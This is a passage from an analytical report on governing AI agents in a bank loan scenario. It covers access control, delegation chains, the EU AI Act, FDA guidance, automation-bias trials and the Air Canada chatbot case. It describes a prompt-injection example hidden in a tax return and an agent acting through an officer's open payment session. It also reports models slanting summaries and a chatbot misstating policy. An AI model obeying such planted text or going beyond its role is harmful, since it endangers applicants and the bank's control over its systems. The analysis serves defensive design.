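Even a sound rule can produce more work than people can do. If 15% of a bank's 1,000 weekly applications meet the condition, officers have 150 files to review, which takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each. If the bank has set aside only 35 hours, the officers can review 105 files properly and leave 45 waiting, or they can give each file 14 minutes and catch fewer errors. If the bank can't find more hours, it should start with the files that have the highest expected loss. It could also test how many files an officer can review before accuracy falls. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit to the *span of control* in management, the number of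 workers one manager can supervise effectively.

Some cases should go to a person whatever the result of the calculation. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its work. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn against adding different risks into a single score, because a low value for one could hide a high value for another. An agent with access to payments remains dangerous even if it scores well on everything else. The loan system therefore escalates signs of fraud without first estimating what the fraud would cost.

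### What each means of enforcement can guarantee

Suppose an applicant hides a sentence in a tax return that tells the system to grant the loan and pay out the money. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the bank enforces the role definition.

The easiest method is to put the definition in the *prompt*, the written instructions that the model receives. The model will usually follow them, but the hidden sentence also reaches it as text, and it may follow that instead. Shajari writes that role prompts can steer behaviour but don't by themselves create an enforceable boundary. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise argue that prompts alone can't reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has powerful tools. IMDA adds that different users tend to write these safeguards inconsistently. A prompt therefore can't guarantee that the model will keep to its role, although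 it is often the only way to give the model rules specific to the bank.

Developers also train their models to respect limits. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under a passage added in September 2025, a model should act within a scope of autonomy that it shares with the user, which covers what sub-goals it may pursue, what side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. It lists staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do as one of the standards of a good professional that Claude should meet.

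This training makes a model more likely to ignore the hidden sentence, and it can help in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. But both documents describe what the developers are aiming for and don't prove that a model always behaves that way. The developer also doesn't know the bank's role definition, so the training works only as well as the bank's instructions allow. The model's behaviour may change when the developer releases a new version, even if the bank changes nothing.

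*Role-based access control* works outside the model. The bank attaches permissions to roles such as "document reader" or "loan approver" and assigns roles to accounts, and the software checks the account before it carries out a request. If the system's account has no role that includes payments, the payment software rejects the order even if the hidden sentence has completely misled the model. This guarantee holds only if every payment request goes through a check on the system's own account. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard can do whatever a person could do there, so if an officer has left the payment program open, the software will treat the agent's clicks as the officer's.

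Access control can also enforce separation of duties. *Static* separation bars any account from holding two conflicting roles, so an account that can propose loans can never approve them. *Dynamic* separation lets one account hold both roles but not use them in the same session. Static separation is safer but less flexible, because a system that proposes some loans can't review any others. Under standard dynamic separation, a system could propose a loan, log out, log in again as a reviewer and pass its own proposal. To prevent this, the software must check who has already worked on the file, not just which role is active. Neither rule detects when two accounts run on copies of the same model, which may make the same errors.

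Ordinary roles also last until somebody removes them. An *expiring credential* gives an agent limited authority for a limited time. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, describes such a credential in IMDA's framework. Before each month's payroll, the human resources director issues a credential to the payroll agent. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, compulsory contribution rates and expense claim limits, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any the credential doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, so no attacker can trick it into revealing them.

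The cap limits how much money an error or attack can move in a month, but a payment to the wrong employee or for the wrong amount may still fit under it. Expiry helps only if the bank applies it consistently. In software from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a user's permission for a coding agent to edit files lasts one session by default, but permission to run a system command is permanent for that project or command. A user could accumulate many standing permissions this way, although the software can prompt the user again if a command looks suspicious.

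A credential can also become outdated before it expires, because the contents of commonly used access tokens are fixed when a server issues them. Ibrahim and Li propose conditions that software checks each time the agent makes a request, such as "only inside the company network" or "only on secure hardware". The agent must satisfy these conditions as well as the institution's existing access rules. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions, but neither shows how well it would work in a real bank.

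Different parts of the loan system's definition therefore need different means of enforcement, and some have no strong one.

| Part of the definition | Strongest enforcement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the current application | A credential that names the application and expires when the officer closes the file | A clerk puts another customer's document in the file. |
| Move no money | Payment software that gives the system's account no role | The system works through an officer's open session. |
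| Handle only loans up to €25,000 | A fixed rule that checks the amount before the system starts | An applicant splits a €40,000 loan into two applications. |
| Recommend nothing | An output form that accepts only amounts, years and page numbers | The system chooses which of two conflicting figures to report. |
| Escalate signs of fraud | Instructions and training, with officers checking a sample of files | The model doesn't notice the fraud. |

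Access control works best on actions, because software can check an action against a rule. The fraud clause requires the system to notice something, and software can't check whether it has. IMDA recommends fixed software limits wherever possible, with more monitoring or human review where the limits are less reliable.

### When one agent delegates to another

When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the meaning of the original request may get lost. Suppose the officer asks the loan system for the applicant's income. The loan system asks a second agent to add up the payments into the applicant's account, and the second agent asks a third to list every incoming payment. The list includes a €4,000 gift from the applicant's sister. The second agent counts the gift in its total, so the loan system reports an income of €31,000 instead of €27,000. Each agent did what it was asked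 and stayed within its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches of intent can spread quickly along such chains when each agent passes on its instructions without questioning them.

Responsibility can also get lost when several agents work on one task. The third agent finished its list, but no agent checked that the total was income. *The Authority Resolution Framework* draws a related point from earlier research on organisations, that completing a delegated task may fulfil only part of what the delegator owes to somebody else. The bank still owes the applicant a correct figure, however many agents worked on it.

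Unlike meaning, authority can be controlled by a simple rule. Ibrahim and Li require it to narrow at each step, a property called *attenuation*. If the loan system may read the whole application, it can let the second agent read only the bank statements, and the second agent can't give the third access to anything more. Each agent also needs its own identity so that the bank can trace an action through the chain to the officer who started it. Common access tokens weren't designed for this. They can represent a chain only by nesting one token inside another, and they don't adapt when circumstances change.

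IMDA recommends that authorisations generally be non-transferable. This is still compatible with chains of delegation between agents if an agent never hands over its own credential. The bank's software would instead issue the next agent a new, narrower credential and record who asked for it.

But attenuation limits each chain separately, so it doesn't stop agents in different chains from leaking a file by combining their permissions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this a failure of permissions to "compose". They propose keeping a map of which agents delegate to each other, exchange messages or share data and tools, so the institution can look for dangerous combinations.

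Agents can produce a bad result together even when each follows its own rule. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-scoring components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had sparse credit records, so the components could judge them less precisely, and they marked applicants down for uncertainty. Every component passed a local check for equal treatment, which took that component's risk estimates as given. But the components also adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about loan losses, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any breach of the local rule. In a second version, a monitor watched the gap, and the software reduced some components' authority and corrected for the disparity, which kept the gap at about 5 points. The monitor could measure the gap directly, which a real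 bank might not be able to do, and the size of the effect depends on the chosen settings. Still, the result shows that a bank can't establish that its lending is fair by checking each system against its own role definition.

### When somebody else really decides

A role definition can also match the official records but not how the institution works. In the discount example from *The Authority Resolution Framework*, everybody relies on the former regional director, who has moved to another post. The official records obscure this. Staff approve urgent discounts by phone or email and enter them in the system afterwards, so the log shows a sequence of events that never happened. The software may still list the former director as the approver. An agent that relies on any one of these records can't know that the others conflict with it.

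The framework proposes three ways to measure the gap between documented and actual authority. Auditors could compare a year of recorded approvals with the emails and notes that show who really made each decision. They could analyse records of meetings and messages to find people more central than their posts suggest. They could also ask staff whom they would consult about a borderline case. The results would be combined into a single score, which would count only after the business, technical and governance departments had each confirmed it. If the score showed a large gap, an agent would refer the decision to a human instead of relying on the official permissions. The framework presents the method as a research proposal, and nobody has tested it in a real organisation.

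A bank could use the first comparison without adopting the score. It could take last year's loans above €10,000 and check whether the officer who signed each one also made the decision. If a deputy without formal authority turned out to be deciding most of them, the bank would still have to choose whether to grant that authority or stop the practice. Granting it would make the records accurate, but it might also let one person propose and approve the same loan, so stopping the practice might be better.

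AI agents also create a new source of informal power, because whoever sets an agent's goals and permissions can influence every decision it takes part in, as the framework points out. That person may be a technician whom no organisation chart lists as a decision-maker. Suppose an engineer at the bank can edit the loan system's permissions file. The engineer could turn the system from an analyst into an approver by adding one line, even though the bank never authorised the engineer to approve loans. The bank should therefore require a second person to confirm any change to a role definition or to the permissions that enforce it, and the system should have no access to either. Shajari makes this a condition for agents that can rewrite their own instructions or memory, which may change how they work but not the limit on their authority.

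## The analyst prepares information

The bank's loan system can settle the outcome of an application without recommending one if it puts wrong facts, or a slanted selection of true ones, in the draft credit file, because a busy loan officer may read only that file. The analyst still looks like the least dangerous of the four functions, since nothing the system writes in the file commits the bank.

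### Permissions and duties

An analyst may read its sources and write a draft, but the draft should have no effect until a person uses it. IMDA distinguishes between agents that can only read a system's data and agents that can also change it. An analyst can't be strictly read-only, because it has to save its findings somewhere, but the bank can give it a separate area for drafts that no other program acts on. If the bank's letter-writing software automatically picked up figures from that area, the analyst would affect applicants even though its permissions hadn't changed. Read access still carries a risk of leaks, which IMDA considers greater if the agent keeps personal data in memory between sessions.

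The bank should require accurate figures, traceable sources and disclosure of gaps. Accuracy covers the label as well as the number. The €31,000 total that included a gift from the applicant's sister was accurate as "payments received" but not as "income". A source is traceable only if the officer can open the cited page and find the figure there. Disclosure should include why a box is empty, because the applicant may have had no income in November, which counts against them, or the November bank statement may be missing, in which case somebody should ask for it.

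Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned a report from the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had confirmed errors in the footnotes and references and would repay the last instalment of its fee. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

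Deloitte, which had signed the contract and delivered the report, gave the partial refund, rather than the model's supplier. Both Deloitte and the department had missed the errors before publication. An outside reader found them by looking up the references, which would have been much harder if the report had cited no sources.

The Singapore bank OCBC uses AI agents as analysts in work similar to the loan case, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Staff at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, write "source of wealth" memos, which explain how clients got their money. The agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and draft the memo using the bank's internal guidelines and benchmarks. They have no authority to decide on credit, risk or whether to accept a client. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extraction, drafting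 or checking. People review the results at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents, and designated reviewers approve the final memo.

The early review is sensible because a wrong figure is easier to spot in a list than in a well-written memo. But the case study doesn't report how often reviewers correct the agents, so we can't tell from it how well the arrangement works. Using benchmarks also brings the agents close to giving an opinion. Stating that a client's dividends are $2 million a year is reporting a fact, but calling them surprisingly high for a company of that size directs the reviewer to a possible problem. IMDA describes the agents' output as "advisory", but under the four-function definitions the agents are analysts as long as the memo doesn't propose accepting or rejecting the client.

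### Whether a selection of facts can be neutral

Suppose the applicant's income fell from €34,000 to €27,000, and the bank statements show ten weeks in the second year with hospital bills and no payments from customers. The system could report that income averaged €30,500, that it fell by 21%, or that it fell in a year when the applicant seems to have been in hospital. All three reports are true and none includes a recommendation, but an officer who reads only the second is more likely to refuse the loan.

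To leave a fact out, a system needs some standard of what matters to the decision, so no selection is entirely neutral. Not every selection is a recommendation, though, because a recommendation names an option. An officer who disagrees with a recommendation can weigh the same facts differently. An omission is harder to resist because the officer doesn't know that anything is missing. In this respect, an analyst that slants its selection of facts may be more dangerous than an advisor that openly recommends an option.

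The bank's rules also affect how close a fact comes to a recommendation. If its lending policy requires officers to refuse anyone whose income fell by more than 20%, then a system that reports a 21% fall has in effect decided the case. The system is still an analyst, since people at the bank wrote the rule, but a small error in the figure could lead the bank to wrongly refuse the loan.

Experiments suggest that a summary can change a reader's judgment even when its writer was only asked to summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) tested five families of language models on summarising and on checking news. The models changed the sentiment of the original text in about 26% of cases and favoured material from its beginning in about 10%. In a separate test, people were 32% more likely to choose to buy a product after reading a model's summary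 of a review than after reading the review itself.

Shoppers have less reason to be careful than loan officers, who can open the original documents and may have to defend their decisions. The 32% therefore doesn't predict how much a summary would change lending. A bank could measure that by giving some officers only the documents and others the documents and a summary, then comparing their decisions.

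The bank could also take most of the selection away from the system by using a fixed form. The form might have fields for each year's income, any month without payments, and the page on which each figure appears. It would still include some facts and omit others, but the bank's staff would have chosen which before anybody applied, and would have to defend the choice. With a free-text summary, the system can choose different facts for each applicant.

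### The exemption in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the legal treatment of many analysts depends on how much they influence decisions. The Act lists eight areas, among them employment and access to essential services, and classifies certain uses in each as *high-risk*. One such use is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage the product's risks, document it in detail and declare that it conforms to the Act before putting it on the market. The deployer must manage the risks of using it, for example by telling the people affected and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

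Article 6(3) allows the provider to exempt a system that has a listed use but doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an influence as material if it affects the substance of a decision, and through that its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. The provider assesses its own system, documents the result and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

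The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission reads narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission also says that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by having a person make the final decision, though the provider may cite human involvement as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

*A narrow procedural task* changes the form or order of information without judging it. Examples include turning unstructured text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories and finding duplicates. A system that files visa documents under "travel itinerary" or "identity documents" can be exempt, but not if it also labels documents as more or less useful, ranks them by value or hides some of them.

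*Improving completed human work* requires a person to have finished an activity and reached a result. The system may then make the result clearer, connect its conclusions to the evidence or flag contradictions, but it may not replace the result with a substantially different one. The Commission points out that the legislators chose the word "improve" rather than "review". A system could qualify if it only tidied up the officer's written reasons, but not if it recalculated the loan and proposed the opposite decision.

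*Detecting decision patterns* means comparing finished human decisions with earlier ones. The Act's example is a system that looks for inconsistencies in how a teacher has graded. This condition gives the system a larger role, because its findings may lead a person to replace the original decision. But that person must properly review everything that went into the decision, and the system may not work out criteria from past cases and propose a new result.

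*A preparatory task*, such as searching or indexing files, comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. A system that gives a benefits officer the relevant laws and internal guidelines could qualify, because it offers general information and doesn't evaluate the claim. If the system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the exemption no longer applies.

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of these conditions. *Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. The exemption is meant for systems that leave the evaluation to somebody else, and a profile is already an evaluation. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment about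 them. The rule also applies when the people profiled aren't the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that compares hiring decisions with earlier patterns loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that would each be exempt. If linked systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, and a part that would have been exempt alone loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A preparatory function can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

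The assessment also depends heavily on the system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider says it is for. The European Commission determines this from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation as a whole. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding credit scoring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a bank using the system to score applicants. A deployer that changes the intended purpose may take on the provider's duties.

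The Commission's recruitment examples show how small a change in the task can remove the exemption.

| Subject of the task | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | The system writes a description from tasks and skills that a recruiter has listed. | The system decides for itself which skills the job requires. |
| CVs | The system organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search. | The system searches CVs by the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. |
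| Applicants' records | The system confirms that a lawyer is on the official register. | The system combines employment, financial and online records into a risk score. |

The examples about CVs are hard to reconcile. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with ten years' experience also gets a list that excludes others. The best explanation is that the recruiter selects the candidates in the exempt case, while the system identifies the matching candidates in the other. But a good enough search function could identify them too, which would remove that difference.

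These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The European Commission presents them on its website as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date won't move automatically if the standards are late again. It also describes a transitional rule under which a system in use before that date comes under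 the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

### Applying the exemption to the loan

The self-employed applicant counts as a natural person, even when borrowing for business. However, in one European Commission example, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated small business from business data alone does not evaluate a natural person. That example is unlikely to apply to this bank, because its system reads the applicant's own tax returns and bank statements. The type of loan also matters, because ordinary loans count as essential services but the Commission excludes special loans for leisure or travel. A system meant only for holiday loans would therefore fall outside this high-risk use.

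None of the Commission's credit examples describes a system that has a listed use but qualifies for the exemption, so the bank and its supplier have to argue from examples in other areas.

Extracting the income figures has the strongest claim to an exemption. It turns documents into structured data, which is a narrow procedural task, and it isn't profiling as long as the system doesn't evaluate what the figures reveal about the applicant. The claim weakens if the system labels the income "unstable" or decides which of two conflicting figures is correct. It probably fails if the figures go straight into a scoring model, because the authorities would then assess the extractor and the model together. The officer could type the same figures into the model by hand, but the supplier would still need to show that the two systems were separable.

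The system also escalates signs of fraud. In credit, the Act makes an exception for systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, and the Commission applies it even if the results later contribute to the credit assessment. A separate tool that looks for forged bank statements could therefore contribute to a rejection without being high-risk. The bank's system doesn't qualify because its main purpose is to extract income data. The Act has no such exception for public benefits, where a system that flags suspicious claims is high-risk because the flag can delay or prevent payment. The difference comes from the legislators' choice of purposes, since a fraud flag can influence both decisions just as much.

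Summarising the file is a closer case. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided that it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, a summary of the loan file could be exempt if the officer has to check it against the tax returns and bank statements, but not if it describes the applicant as a doubtful borrower. This check is especially important because, as the experiment by Alessa and colleagues suggests, a model may change the tone of a text without being asked to evaluate it. However, reading the documents reduces the time the bank saves by using a summary.

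Computing a credit score is high-risk, even if an officer signs the decision. The Commission gives a nearly identical example, a number based on a person's payment behaviour and income that supports a decision on consumer credit. Computing the score involves evaluating the applicant's economic situation and predicting whether they will repay, which is profiling, so none of the four conditions can exempt it.

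The legal categories don't match the four functions. A system that only reports a credit score of 580 is an analyst, but it has to meet the same high-risk requirements as one that recommends refusing the loan. Under data protection law, the score itself may count as the decision.

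## The advisor recommends

If the bank lets its loan system add "refuse" to the income figures, the system becomes an advisor. An advisor ranks or selects options, and somebody else keeps the decision. The system can give advice without using the word "recommend", for example by listing three possible loans with its preferred one at the top, or by producing a form on which "refuse" is already ticked but the officer can change it. Whether the officer really keeps the decision is harder to establish. An officer may have the right to disagree but never use it, and the law may then treat the recommendation as the decision.

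### What the advised person needs

An advisor must give a person what they need to decide well. The loan officer needs reasons, because "refuse" alone gives the officer nothing to check. If the advisor says "Refuse, because income fell by 21%", the officer can check the bank statements, where the hospital bills suggest why it fell. The evidence must also support the reasons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, warn that a model's answer may not reflect the documents it cites, even when those documents look relevant.

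The officer also needs to know how uncertain the recommendation is. With ten files and one hour, the officer should spend most of the hour on the close cases, but can't tell which those are if every recommendation looks equally firm. Alternatives matter because the bank can do more than grant or refuse €20,000. The applicant might be able to afford €12,000, or the full amount over a longer period, and an officer who sees only "refuse" may not think of either.

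The officer needs information about the advisor as well as the loan. If the software supplier earns a fee for every loan the bank grants, it has a conflict of interest, because it earns more if the system recommends more loans. The officer should also know what the system can't do well. If the supplier tested it only on people with salaries, the system's advice about a self-employed applicant may be little better than a guess, and the recommendation itself wouldn't show this.

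Suppose the bank puts a chatbot on its website, and the applicant asks it which loan to take. The applicant needs the same five things but has far less to check them against. The officer can open the file, knows the lending policy and can ask a colleague, while the applicant may have only the bank's word. The officer and the loan system also serve the same institution, whereas the bank may earn more if the applicant borrows more or adds insurance. The bank can rely partly on its officers to catch bad advice, but it has to get its advice to customers right before they read it.

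### The FDA's test for advice to clinicians

In US law, whether medical software is regulated as a device can depend on whether its users can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and the developer may need the agency's permission before selling it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets them.

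Under the first two criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work with medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines. Under the third, it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

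The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating which professionals and patients the software is for, what data it needs, how its method works and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected data about the particular patient. These recommendations cover much of what a loan officer would need to know about a system's reasons, its uncertainty and the limits of its competence.

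Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, however well the developer explains it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA connects this lack of time to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it adequately. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The same reasoning applies to a loan officer who has two minutes per file.

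*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the FDA's 2026 guidance with the stricter 2022 version it replaced. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single specific answer instead of a list of options. The agency still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In such cases, a program may suggest a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

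The FDA also dropped its statement that a risk score for a specific disease always fails the third criterion. It will now tolerate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Developers may describe their methods in less detail than before, and the FDA wants them to put the most useful information first so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed.

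Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA could later stop tolerating single answers, since it hasn't changed its reading of the law on them. They also question whether it has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the FDA hasn't defined when a single option is "clinically appropriate" or when a decision is time-critical. Both commentaries describe the 6 January version and find no mention of AI in it, but the 29 January version includes AI techniques among the methods a developer might summarise.

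Under the EU's AI Act, a system that recommends refusing a loan can't qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, even if a loan officer makes the decision. In US medicine, by contrast, a system that makes a recommendation can be exempt from the medical device rules because a professional is able to check the recommendation.

That exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. Such software remains a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* gives the usual reason, which is that a professional is better able than a patient to recognise a questionable answer. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered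 Medical Devices*, the agency is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes information for patients any less directive. It also notes that a long conversation can move from informing a patient to directing what the patient does, so a chatbot could start as an analyst and become an advisor.

### Whether people check the advice they get

The FDA's test assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge whether it is right. Recent experiments only partly support this assumption.

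Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported that answer and could change their own. They got 29.2% of the questions wrong alone and 17.4% wrong after seeing the advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

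The physicians' reactions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported the system's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the system's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The physician was wrong and the system right | The physician adopted the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) | 17 of 50 cases (34.0%) |
| The physician was right and the system wrong | The physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) | 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) |

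Apparent support made the physicians more willing to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The lower row contains only 48 cases, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been the hardest to recognise as wrong. But the result is a reason not to treat citations as a sufficient safeguard. A loan officer who opens the cited tax return and finds the right income figure may conclude too quickly that the recommendation to refuse the loan is also right.

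*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

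Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. First-choice diagnoses were wrong in 9.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 23.9% in the group given faulty advice. The 14-point gap probably understates the harm, because half of the recommendations the second group received were unaltered. If those helped both groups equally, faulty advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

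The trial showed that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by faulty AI advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because all the physicians had received it, or whether faulty advice was worse than none, because there was no group without AI advice.

A more specific warning may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).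 Since the group received both kinds of warning, the trial can't show which one worked.

Explanations and experience appear to protect clinicians only partly from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

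None of these experiments can show how often advice misleads people in daily work. In the two trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, for one group in one trial and for everyone in the other. That is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from software in regular use. Participants who noticed one error might have become suspicious of the rest. At work, people might see months of good advice before the first serious error, and by then they may have stopped checking it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also notes that most randomised studies use fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

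A doctor may discover a wrong diagnosis when the patient fails to recover, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Loan officers therefore have fewer chances to learn when to distrust their system. A bank could test how its officers respond to errors by planting known ones in practice files, as long as those files aren't used to decide real applications.

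### The fiduciary duty in automated investment advice

US investment law relies less on the client's ability to check the advice than on the adviser's duty to the client. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a *fiduciary*, meaning it must act in the client's best interest. The Supreme Court relied on this principle in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The adviser in that case bought shares, recommended them to its clients, and sold its own once the price had risen. The Court held that it had to disclose this practice to its clients.

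The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, divided the duty into two parts in a 2019 interpretation. Under the duty of care, the adviser must understand the client's goals well enough to give suitable advice. Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser may not put its own interests ahead of the client's and must disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

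The duty also applies when software produces the advice. A *robo-adviser* typically asks a client about age, income and willingness to take risks, and then selects a portfolio. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff treated registered robo-advisers as having the same fiduciary obligations as other advisers. The duty belongs to the firm, since a program can't be loyal or promise anything. The staff suggested that firms explain their algorithms' assumptions and limits and how far humans are involved. They also advised firms to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information and how to handle contradictory answers.

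A firm can build a conflict of interest into advisory software, and a client could read every recommendation without discovering it. In June 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about their robo-adviser, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, the program kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, although the firm's own analysis showed that this would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab's affiliated bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

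Many robo-advisers also buy and sell for the client without asking each time. Under the four-function definitions they are approvers, although their service still legally counts as advice. The fiduciary duty therefore depends on the relationship between firm and client rather than the system's function. Under US law, a bank is ordinarily not a borrower's fiduciary, so a bank chatbot that steers an applicant towards a larger loan wouldn't breach this duty, though it might break consumer protection rules.

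### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An institution can be liable for careless advice to a customer even if it isn't a fiduciary. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, customers could still claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there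 was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late claims.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The following February, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline later argued before the tribunal that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure, that the correct rule was on its website, and that its contract terms excluded the claim. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

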